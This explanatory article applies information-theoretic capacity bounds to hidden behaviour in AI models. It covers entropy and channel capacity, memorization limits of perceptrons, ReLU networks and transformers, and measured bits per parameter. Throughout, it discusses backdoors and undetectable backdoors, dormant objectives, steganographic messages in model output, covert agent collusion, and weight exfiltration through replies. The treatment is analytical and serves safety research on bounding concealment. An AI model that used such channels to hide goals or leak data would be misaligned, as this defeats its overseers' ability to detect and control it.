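# Information-theoretic capacity bounds on hidden behaviour in AI models

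## What it means to limit hidden behaviour by counting bits

A capacity bound is an upper limit on how much information a system can store or send, no matter what it is used for or how well it is designed. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, provides such bounds for telegraph lines, memory devices and ciphers. Some AI safety researchers want to know whether it can also provide them for neural networks, particularly for what a network contains or does without its operators' knowledge.

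A trained network is stored as a file of fixed size. V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that training sets. A model's numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. At 16 bits each, a common choice, V4-Pro would take up 25.6 trillion bits, or 3.2 terabytes. The question is whether that size can limit what the model conceals.

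The meaning of a bit count depends on what is hidden. If a model has memorized parts of its training data that nobody has yet extracted, such as private letters, the count is the size of those passages after the best possible compression. If a model's output carries messages that a human reader does not notice, the count measures how many different messages a text of a given length can convey. A model may also have a dormant objective, which is a goal or policy it acts on only under certain conditions, whether someone planted it or it arose in training. In that case, the count is the length of the shortest description of when the model switches to that objective and what it then does, given everything the model already contains.

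### The units

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word to J. W. Tukey and explained it with relays. Each relay has two stable positions, so N relays have 2^N joint states and store N bits. In general, B bits can distinguish at most 2^B possibilities, so ten bits can distinguish at most 1,024.

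Entropy extends the count to options that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome of a random source under the best possible code. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses one bit for A, two for B and three each for C and D, which averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits a letter, the lowest average any code can achieve. Four equally likely letters would need 2 bits each, so a predictable source carries less information than its alphabet allows. English is also predictable, and Shannon estimated its redundancy at roughly 50 percent, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long.

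Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. To calculate it for a noisy line, Shannon started with the information sent and subtracted the uncertainty about the message that remains once the signal has arrived. Suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits a digit, so 919 bits a second get through. The result is less than 990 because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Subtracting only the number of wrong digits would also give 500 bits a second for a line that flips half its digits, even though the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

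Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. It equals the mutual information under the best possible choice of input. A noiseless teletype with 32 symbols of equal duration has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol, because 2^5 = 32. The noisy line has a capacity of 919 bits a second. Below that rate, suitable coding can make errors arbitrarily rare. If a sender puts 1,000 bits a second into the line, the receiver ends up at least 81 bits a second short. This is true of any coding scheme, which makes capacity attractive for safety work.

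For classifiers, programs that answer yes or no to each input, theorists often use another count, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "yes to every number above t", with one rule for each t, have a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either label, depending on t, but no t gives yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger.

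A model with B bits of weights belongs to a class whose VC dimension is at most B, because labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d different classifiers and B bits can encode at most 2^B. The VC dimension can be much smaller than B. For example, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the class of functions that return yes on exactly one input. If the inputs are 40 bits long, singling out one member of the class takes 40 bits, but the VC dimension is 1 because no member returns yes on two inputs.

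Such a function is also the simplest picture of a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger can be a whole input or a feature of one. If it is one particular 40-bit string, a tester who tries a million random 40-bit strings has slightly less than one chance in a million of hitting it.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time are at distance 0.01. Someone who sees one toss, and who thinks both coins equally likely beforehand, can name the right coin with probability at most (1 + 0.01)/2, or 50.5 percent. With 10,000 tosses, the distance between the distributions of the full sequences grows to about 0.68, and the best guess is right about 84 percent of the time. An inspector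 who receives a single model file has only one sample, like someone who sees one toss.

Steganography hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, while cryptography makes a message unreadable without hiding that it exists. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard example of a digital picture, in which each pixel has one byte each for red, green and blue. Changing the lowest bit of each byte makes no visible difference, so a picture of a million pixels has room for 3 million hidden bits. Network weights can also hold hidden data. The paper cites tests on ten kinds of model, from linear regression to image networks, that found room for 19 to 27 hidden bits in every 32-bit weight. File size therefore gives only an upper limit on how much a network could contain, and is a poor guide to how much it has learned, which experimenters measure separately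 in bits per parameter.

### Available bits and needed bits

Every capacity argument about hidden behaviour compares an upper limit on the bits available with a lower limit on the bits the behaviour needs. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the behaviour is impossible. Otherwise, the behaviour may or may not be present.

Shannon made an early argument of this kind in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Perfect secrecy means that an interceptor learns nothing about a message from its enciphered form, and Shannon proved that it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With a million possible messages, a sender needs at least a million possible keys, or about 20 bits of key, so no cipher with a 19-bit key can provide perfect secrecy.

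*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the theft of a model's weights through the model's own replies. A secret that is equally likely to be any of q possibilities contains log2 q bits. If each message carries at most C bits, then n messages carry at most nC, so recovering the secret reliably takes at least about (log2 q)/C messages. If a monitor could guarantee that each reply carried no more than 1,000 hidden bits, a million replies would leak at most a billion bits, and leaking all the weights of a secret model the size of V4-Pro would take at least 25.6 billion replies. The same monitor would not protect a 256-bit cryptographic key, because the whole key fits in a single reply.

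The size of the file in the example is an upper limit on the information it contains, but the argument depends on a lower limit on what the thief must send. If the thief could compress the file to a tenth of its size and still reproduce an equally useful model, only 2.56 trillion bits would have to be sent. That is still far more than a million replies could carry, though the margin is ten times smaller. It is also easy to confuse upper and lower limits when interpreting measurements. Extracting a certain amount of memorized text from a model gives only a lower limit on how much the model stores. Building a backdoor in 500 bits gives only an upper limit on the number of bits required, since a cleverer builder might manage with 50.

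The size of a model's file can rule out large hidden content, but not small. A 3.2-terabyte model cannot contain a 4-terabyte archive of random data, and we can be sure of this without inspecting its weights. The model could still contain any one document from the archive, and counting bits does not reveal which. A dormant rule is much harder to exclude. If a programmer could state the rule in 100 characters of ordinary 8-bit text, it takes up at most about 800 bits, or one part in 32 billion of the file. A useful guarantee against such a rule would require a far tighter limit on the bits available to store it.

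### Limits on information and limits on computation

A counting bound holds even against an opponent with unlimited time and computing power, while many other limits hold only against one who has to finish in feasible time. Shannon drew this distinction in 1949, using the terms theoretical and practical secrecy. For example, the simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. By Shannon's calculation, some 30 letters of intercepted English leave just one plausible solution, so the cipher no longer has theoretical secrecy. Trying every key at a billion a second would still take about 13 billion years.

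Puzzle solvers quickly break such ciphers by counting letters. One slow method doesn't rule out a faster one, and a computational limit has to cover every feasible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. No one knows how to prove such a limit outright for the problems that matter in cryptography, so cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are explicit conjectures that some well-studied problem has no feasible solution.

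The theory of backdoors has both kinds of limit. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test, even with unlimited computing power, can reliably tell the altered model from an honest one. It is computationally undetectable if no feasible test can do so under a stated hardness assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the statistical version for one class of deep networks. The distributions of honest and backdoored weights are close in total variation distance, so an inspector who can read every weight does little better than chance. The claim that only the trainer can exploit the backdoor still depends on the hardness of the lattice problems that also underlie post-quantum cryptography, because an outsider with unlimited time could find the secret behind the backdoor by trying all the candidates. Finding it would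 not expose the trainer, because honest networks of this class contain similar secrets.

Christiano and colleagues find a gap between the information-theoretic and computational limits on a defender. Their defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends almost entirely on how rarely the backdoored model differs from the original, relative to the VC dimension of the model class. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to feasible computation has no workable strategy for the broad class of polynomial-size circuits.

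Statistical limits can hinder an overseer as well as help. A cap on channel capacity limits how much information a model can send through the channel, however capable the model becomes. But when the total variation distance between two distributions is small, even a very capable inspector can't reliably tell them apart.

### Where the question comes from

Secrecy was part of information theory from the beginning. As the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) pointed out, Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1949 both grew out of a classified 1945 report on cryptography. But Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* sets aside invisible ink and messages concealed in innocent text as "primarily a psychological problem". Christian Cachin later developed a mathematical model of hidden messages, in which a hidden channel is secure when its output is statistically close to the cover distribution,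 the distribution of ordinary content among which the messages must pass. To get closer to that distribution, the sender has to send information more slowly. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies Cachin's model to groups of AI agents.

The idea of bounding what an untrusted program can leak goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In the paper's scenario, a customer gives private data to a service, which is a program somebody else wrote. If the service does its job badly, the output is evidence of that, but there is generally no sign when it passes the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and wanted a solution that would work for any program without requiring anyone to understand how the program worked.

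Some leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file the service's owner can read, but others are less so. The service could encode data in the bill it sends, since its owner must get a copy. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. The service could also vary its demands on the machine and let another program watch the machine's performance. This channel is noisy, but by Shannon's theory a suitable code will send information through it reliably at some rate, perhaps a very low one, unless the effect on performance is exactly zero.

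Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer specify everything the service feeds into such channels, and to have the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Because this could be inefficient, Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead for customers willing to accept some leakage. Computer security standards later specified bandwidth figures for covert channels.

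In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls for proofs of what AI systems can and cannot hide. AISI also supports alignment research through *The Alignment Project*, an international fund launched in 2025. The fund's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects across the field. Applications are closed, and AISI thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

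AISI lists four unsolved problems on steganography. The first is whether there are theoretical bounds on what a model can encode in natural language. The second is how much of that a model could manage in practice, given that cryptographically strong schemes usually need far deeper circuits than a language model's internal computation provides, and that training might never reward learning them. The third is whether anyone can prove bounds for countermeasures already in use, such as paraphrasing a model's text or monitoring it. The fourth is how an investigator can build a faint sign of hidden messages into strong evidence without raising many false alarms.

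AISI asks when defence against backdoors is possible, whether defence has better formal definitions, whether further training removes a backdoor and what other methods might work. It adds two more technical problems. The first, from the work of Christiano and colleagues, is to find a natural class of models that a defender can protect efficiently even though no efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. The second is to find a more general way to build undetectable backdoors than the 2022 method of Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, which requires a network with a special algebraic structure built on the cosine function. The new method should impose less structure. A construction by Bogdanov and colleagues partly solves this second problem. It works for networks of many layers, but the first layer has to be a fixed matrix of random numbers, and the later layers may not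 stretch or squeeze distances too much.

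## Proved limits on what a network can memorize

A file of B bits can encode at most 2^B different functions, and there are 2^N ways to label N inputs yes or no. Memorizing arbitrary yes/no labels for N inputs therefore takes at least N bits. If each label is one of C options, it takes at least N log2 C bits by the same argument.

The argument uses no facts about the file's contents, so it holds for every architecture and training method. However, B must include everything that may vary with the labels, including any database the model consults and, if an engineer chooses the network's wiring after seeing the labels, a description of that wiring. With that proviso, a model of V4-Pro's size at 16 bits per parameter cannot memorize arbitrary labels for more than 25.6 trillion inputs.

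A model stored in slightly too few bits almost always fails to fit random labels. A B-bit model can match at most 2^B of the 2^N possible labellings of N examples, so if each label is a fair coin toss, the chance that any setting of the model's bits fits them all is at most 2^(B−N). For a model 20 bits too short, that is less than one in a million. Allowing 1 percent of the labels to be wrong only lowers the requirement from N bits to about 0.919N, because each function is then close enough to at most about 2^(0.081N) labellings. The same fraction, 0.919, is Shannon's capacity for a binary channel that randomly flips 1 percent of its bits.

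### Patterns per weight

Long before large networks existed, theorists asked how much a single artificial neuron can memorize. A linear threshold unit multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum is positive. Its weights define a flat boundary through the origin of a d-dimensional space, separating the yes points from the no points. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts the ways such a boundary can label a set of points. It was a report for the US Air Force and preceded a better-known 1965 paper.

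*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(N, d) be the number of labellings of N points that the unit can produce, assuming that no d of the points are linearly dependent. Every labelling of the N points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some boundary separates the old points correctly and passes through the new one, because a slight tilt then puts the new point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), which gives C(N, d) as twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to d−1.

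With two weights, the unit can produce all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. For N points and d weights, the share of labellings it can produce is exactly one half when N = 2d, and for large d the share drops steeply around that value. A unit with 1,000 weights can produce all but about one in a million of the labellings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 of the labellings of 2,200. Cover therefore put the unit's natural capacity at two random patterns per weight. Its VC dimension is half that, only d, because VC dimension requires the unit to produce every labelling rather than just typical ones, and any d + 1 points have some labelling that it cannot produce.

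The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1987 and 1988 by a different method. Gardner treated the list of weights as a point on a high-dimensional sphere and calculated what fraction of the sphere classifies all the patterns correctly. Each new pattern shrinks this fraction, which typically reaches zero at two patterns per weight. According to Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, the method also works for biased or correlated patterns, which Cover's analysis did not handle. Gardner's method relied on techniques from statistical physics that lacked a rigorous basis. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula in 2002, as Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024) recount in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*.

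Cover and Gardner allowed weights of unlimited precision, so their results do not give a number of bits. Krauth and Mézard studied weights that are either +1 or −1, so each holds exactly one bit. A unit with N such weights has 2^N possible settings. Each setting classifies a random pattern correctly with probability one half, so each new pattern halves the expected number of settings that classify every pattern correctly. After slightly more than N patterns there are probably none left, so the unit can store at most one pattern per weight, as the counting bound requires. Krauth and Mézard predicted that the true capacity is about 0.83 patterns per weight.

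Proving the predicted capacity took 37 years. Altschuler and Tikhomirov derived an upper limit of 0.847 from Gardner's formula. Ding and Sun had shown that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and Huang later showed that it is no greater, but each proof assumed a numerical condition that nobody had rigorously checked. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with computer-assisted interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding error. The capacity is 0.83308 patterns per weight, so even this very simple device can use 83 percent of the bits in its weights to store arbitrary labels.

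### Trading parameters for precision

In a ReLU network, each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers is at most a constant times WL log W. The paper also gives networks that reach a constant times WL log(W/L), so there is little room to improve the upper limit. For networks of threshold units, which output only yes or no, the VC dimension grows as W log W, with no factor of L.

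A deep ReLU network can therefore label many more points than it has parameters, by storing many labels in the digits of a single weight. Suppose the inputs form a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The builder writes the labels of each row as the 1,000 binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects the weight for the input's row, and the later layers extract its digits to find the label for the input's column. By the formulas of Bartlett and colleagues, 33,002 parameters in 5,003 layers are enough to label the million points in every possible way. But 1,000 of these parameters must hold 1,000 bits each. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole network would hold only 528,032 bits, fewer than the million that the counting bound requires for every possible labelling.

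Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can memorize any N points with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided the points are at least some minimum distance apart. Some condition like this is necessary, because Sontag proved in 1997 that arbitrary sets of N points can require about N/2 parameters.

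Their network first projects the points onto a line, keeping them at least two units apart. It divides the line into about √N intervals, each containing about √N points. The weights store two very long whole numbers for each interval, one encoding the positions of its points and the other their labels. For each input, the network selects the two numbers for the input's interval, checks the positions one by one until it finds a match, and outputs the corresponding label.

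This is consistent with the counting bound because each parameter needs about √N bits. To memorize labels for a trillion points (N = 10^12), the method uses about a million parameters of about a million bits each, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The total is 10^12 bits, or 125 gigabytes, which is the minimum the counting bound allows. Each parameter would have about 300,000 decimal digits, and the network would have about a million layers. A fixed architecture with ordinary 16-bit parameters would need at least 62.5 billion of them.

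Vardi and colleagues proved that a network can memorize N points with fewer parameters if each parameter has more bits. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, about N^(1−ε) parameters are enough if each has about N^ε bits, and a network with that many parameters cannot use fewer bits. For example, a billion parameters of 1,000 bits each could memorize a trillion points. Beyond √N bits per parameter, extra precision no longer reduces the number of parameters needed, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most about W², even with infinitely precise weights. A million parameters therefore cannot memorize many more than a trillion points.

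That last limit depends on the type of unit. A classifier that answers yes when sin(ωx) is positive has only one parameter, ω, yet it can label some arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. In any architecture, a single weight with unlimited digits could contain an entire archive. A parameter count therefore limits capacity only if the precision is also specified. Once the precision is known, counting the bits in the weights tends to give the tighter limit for large models. For a ReLU network with 1.6 trillion parameters and 100 layers, WL log2 W is about 6.5 × 10^15, some 250 times the number of bits in a 16-bit file. VC dimension is more useful where it is far smaller than the number of bits in the file, as in Christiano and colleagues' work on defence against backdoors.

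### Transformers

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved bounds on memorization by transformers, the architecture language models use. They considered two tasks that involve tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model memorizes one label for each of N texts, and about √N parameters are enough, almost regardless of how long the texts are. In sequence-to-sequence prediction, it memorizes a label for every token, and about √(nN) parameters are enough if each text has n tokens. For a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, that is on the order of 1,000 parameters for the first task and 30,000 for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

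The construction needs only one attention layer, which simply takes an average. Feed-forward layers first turn each token into a number, chosen so that different texts have different averages. The average then identifies the text, and more feed-forward layers look up its label using the method of Vardi and colleagues. An average ignores word order, so the theorem requires "Ann paid Bob today" and "Bob paid Ann today" to have the same label. Practical language models avoid this restriction by giving the network information about each token's position.

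Kajitsuka and Sato also proved lower bounds that match these figures up to logarithmic factors. The bound for next-token prediction covers ordinary transformers, but the one for sequence-to-sequence prediction covers only those with "hardmax" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. Real models use softmax, which spreads attention smoothly over all tokens, and whether softmax transformers can memorize sequence-to-sequence data with far fewer parameters is an open problem. A lower bound on total bits holds for any kind of attention. There are 2^(nN) ways to put yes/no labels on nN distinct tokens, so a transformer that can memorize any of these labelings needs at least nN bits. Kajitsuka and Sato's construction uses about √(nN) parameters of about √(nN) bits each, for a total close to this minimum.

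More recent theorems focus more on precision. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) gives a family of functions, one for each whole number m, for which a simple one-head transformer needs precision proportional to m. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) shows that, if precision is limited, no transformer of fixed size can memorize some collections of sentences once the sentences become long enough, even though the collections contain only a fixed number of sentences and their labels take only a few bits. Letting the model write out intermediate steps does not help, but unlimited precision does.

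*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) builds a feed-forward block that stores F facts using a small multiple of log2 F bits per parameter. For a billion facts, log2 F is about 30, so this storage does not need million-bit numbers. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) extends the √N method to networks that must also give the right label in a small region around each memorized point, again with weights of about √N bits.

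### Training and structured data

All these constructions set the weights by hand. Vardi and colleagues left open whether gradient descent, the standard training method of many small error-reducing adjustments, can find networks that memorize with far fewer parameters than data points. Training can store far less than the optimum. Krauth and Mézard cite Hebb's rule, an early learning method that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. It stores about 0.14 patterns per weight, while the optimum is 2. Rounding each weight to +1 or −1 lowers this to about 0.1, while the optimum for such weights is 0.83. An upper limit derived by counting holds for any training method, and also when someone edits the weights directly.

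Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tested how well transformers memorize facts when trained by gradient descent. They generated random facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn to recall them all. The required width grew logarithmically with the number of facts. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617 parameters.

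These layers cannot have stored all the facts. Storing each fact means specifying one of 16,640 possible objects, which takes about 14 bits, so the whole set takes about 700,000 bits. The layers' 4,617 parameters hold fewer than 150,000 bits, even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must have been in the embedding table, a list of trained numbers for each entity and relation, which made up 99 percent of all parameters. The whole model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to what some earlier experiments had measured.

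The results depended heavily on the training recipe. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5. A model that fails to memorize something under one recipe may therefore have ample capacity for it. Depth also helped less than the theory allows. In Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, a network of fixed width can memorize a number of labels that grows roughly with the square of its depth, but in the experiments, doubling the number of layers less than doubled the number of facts memorized. The deeper models used up more of their fixed training budget, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

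Parts of real data can also be predicted from other parts, unlike random labels. Basareh and colleagues tested symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A", and two-step relations, where a mother's parent is a grandparent. With 360 or more facts, well-tuned models needed less width for these than for random facts. With the limited tuning, they needed as much width as for random facts, so the models had the capacity to exploit the pattern but did not learn to do so in training.

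The counting bound therefore limits how much arbitrary information a model can hold, which may have little to do with how many inputs it handles correctly. No computer could store a table of the products of all 2^80 pairs of 40-bit numbers, but a short program can multiply any pair. Similarly, a short rule can apply to an unlimited number of texts, for example by giving one particular answer to every text that contains a certain phrase.

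## Measured storage in language models

The counting bound limits how much any model of a given size could memorize. Finding out how much a language model actually memorizes in ordinary training requires experiments, and the model's output alone rarely settles the question. A model that completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" may have stored one particular sentence or picked up the fact from thousands of them. If it continues "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10", it may have stored nothing about that sequence.

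In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to separate "unintended memorization", the information a model contains about a specific dataset, from "generalization", the information it contains about the process that produced the data.

### Separating memorization from generalization

The first definition sets total memorization equal to the mutual information between the training data X and the trained model M, which is H(X) − H(X | M). This is how many fewer bits it takes to describe the data with the model than without it.

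Some of that saving comes from general patterns such as English spelling. Morris and colleagues exclude this part by assuming that G is already known. Unintended memorization is the saving the model still provides given G, H(X | G) − H(X | G, M), and generalization is the total saving minus this amount.

Entropy is an average over all the datasets that the process could have produced, but an auditor has one model and one set of texts. The second definition therefore uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined for a single text as the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so Morris and colleagues approximate it with the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts text into a compressor. If the model gives a text probability p, the compressed text takes about −log2 p bits, so a text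 with probability 1/1,024 takes about ten bits.

A second model, trained on much more text, stands in for the generating process. If a passage takes 150 bits under this reference model and 30 bits under the model being tested, the tested model has 120 bits of unintended memorization about the passage. If the passage took 170 bits under the tested model instead, the count would be zero, because the method uses whichever of the two codes is shorter. A poor reference model would make ordinary regularities of English look like memorized details of the passage.

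### Random strings

Random strings remove the need for a reference model, because they contain no patterns to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from 2,048 options. Each token therefore takes 11 bits to encode, and each string takes 704. No string gives any information about another, so if a trained model compresses one of its training strings to 100 bits, it must have stored 604 bits about that string. As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored strings that their models had never seen, and the models always compressed these by less than a quarter of a bit per string on average.

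To measure a model's capacity, experimenters train fresh copies on larger and larger sets of strings until the number of bits they memorize stops rising. A small set is not enough, since the model may memorize all of it and still have capacity left. Tan and colleagues did this with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can share as a separate file. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits when the strings contained 1.4 million bits, the same amount at 2.9 million, and 653,000 at 5.8 million, so storage levelled off at 3.2 to 3.3 bits per parameter.

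Morris and colleagues found that for whole GPT-style models, the plateau rises in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. The average was 3.51 bits for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for models trained in the 32-bit format float32. Doubling the precision raised the plateau by only 9 percent, so the share of available bits used fell from 22 percent to 12. This is probably because the last digits of a weight affect the output so little that gradient descent cannot make much use of them.

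These figures also depend on how long the models are trained. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it had stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Gains had slowed by the end, but each doubling of the training time still added 2 to 4 percent. Such measurements are therefore lower limits on what the same weights could store with longer or better training.

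### Ordinary text

On ordinary text, unintended memorization rises with the size of the dataset until it fills the model's capacity. The model can still reduce its errors after that by learning patterns that many passages share, but not by memorizing more. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that unintended memorization then falls as the models begin to generalize. They also derived scaling laws for membership inference, the task of determining whether a given passage was in the training data, which gets harder as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity.

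However, a model can generalize without running out of capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained tiny transformers on division modulo a prime number, which a model can memorize as a table or learn as a rule. Some models learned the rule immediately, even though they had far more capacity than they needed to memorize the table. Larger models memorized the table first and learned the rule later, a delay called grokking.

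Song and Ye's explanation is that a model tends to do first whichever it can do faster. Spare capacity makes memorization faster. The time needed to memorize random labels grew roughly exponentially with the fraction of the model's capacity that they took up. By their fitted formula, memorization takes about 21 passes through the data if the labels fill 5 percent of capacity, and about 3,100 passes if they fill half.

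*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that large models trained on ordinary text have a capacity for random facts that is orders of magnitude smaller than their number of parameters, because structured knowledge crowds such facts out and training methods discourage pure memorization. The argument is theoretical and supports a modelling choice, so it does not provide a number that an auditor could use.

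A model may store a particular passage nearly in full even if it stores almost nothing of the average passage. Tan and colleagues planted random codes in the data for a fine-tuning task. A two-digit code contains 6.6 bits, and the adapter stored 5.4 of them on average after 12 exposures. An eight-digit code contains 26.4 bits, of which the adapter stored 4.5 after three exposures and 23.8 after 48.

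Those results are for supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answers. Tan and colleagues also trained the same kind of adapter on the same data with reinforcement learning, which only rewards answers the model produces itself. That adapter stored none of the codes, because the model hardly ever guessed one. On an arithmetic task, where the model often produced the right answer unaided, reinforcement learning stored about a third as much information about individual training examples as supervised fine-tuning did.

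### Why the measurements disagree

The best-known alternative to the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is 2 bits, from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They generated biographies of imaginary people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These facts amount to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. To calculate how much a model had learned, they added up its errors on the words that state these facts and ignored the other words. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they reached about 1 bit.

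Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, so their total omits any capacity their models used to learn to write English. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Basareh and colleagues obtained almost the same figure with bare triples instead of sentences. Their models stored 0.72 to 1.80 bits per parameter for the five smallest sets of facts and 2.04 to 2.19 for the six largest, with signs of levelling off. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuned the training recipe thoroughly, so undertraining is not an obvious explanation either.

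Basareh and colleagues' stricter standard of success may account for part of the gap. They required a model to recall every fact, whereas the random-string method counts partial memorization of a set too large to store in full. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, an adapter stored 93 percent of the information in 1,600 strings, or 1.91 bits per parameter. Given 3,200 strings, it stored 54 percent of the information, or 2.22 bits per parameter.

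Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter for their own family of transformers. The models were small, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and several of the settings discourage memorization. Training used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Each example supplied a single label worth less than 7 bits, and training stopped if the error had not improved for 100 passes. Song and Ye use the figure to compare their own models and state that it is not an upper limit for the architecture.

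The location of the trainable weights also matters. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters each. One attached to the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one attached to the attention layers stored 2.03. Allen-Zhu and Li found no such difference when they trained whole models for long enough. Models without feed-forward layers reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, though after 100 exposures they stored less than two-thirds as much as ordinary models.

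A low measurement can also have a trivial cause. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's output layer was scaled so that no token could get a probability above about 2 percent, which prevented the adapter from expressing most of what it might have stored. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than it did on a pretrained network. Treating 0.71 as an upper limit would therefore have underestimated the adapter's capacity by a factor of more than four.

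### Rounding and mixtures of experts

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantization, which rounds a model's weights after training to make the model cheaper to run. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on stored knowledge, even in models already storing 2 bits per parameter, so half of each weight's bits had contributed almost nothing to the facts the model could recall. Rounding to 4 bits cut stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. Four bits per weight are in principle more than enough to store 2 bits of knowledge, so the loss comes from the rounding method. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training with the rounding in place might avoid it.

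Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token. Their capacity per parameter, counting all parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models. A storage estimate should therefore use the total number of parameters rather than only the active ones.

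### Inferring a model's size from its facts

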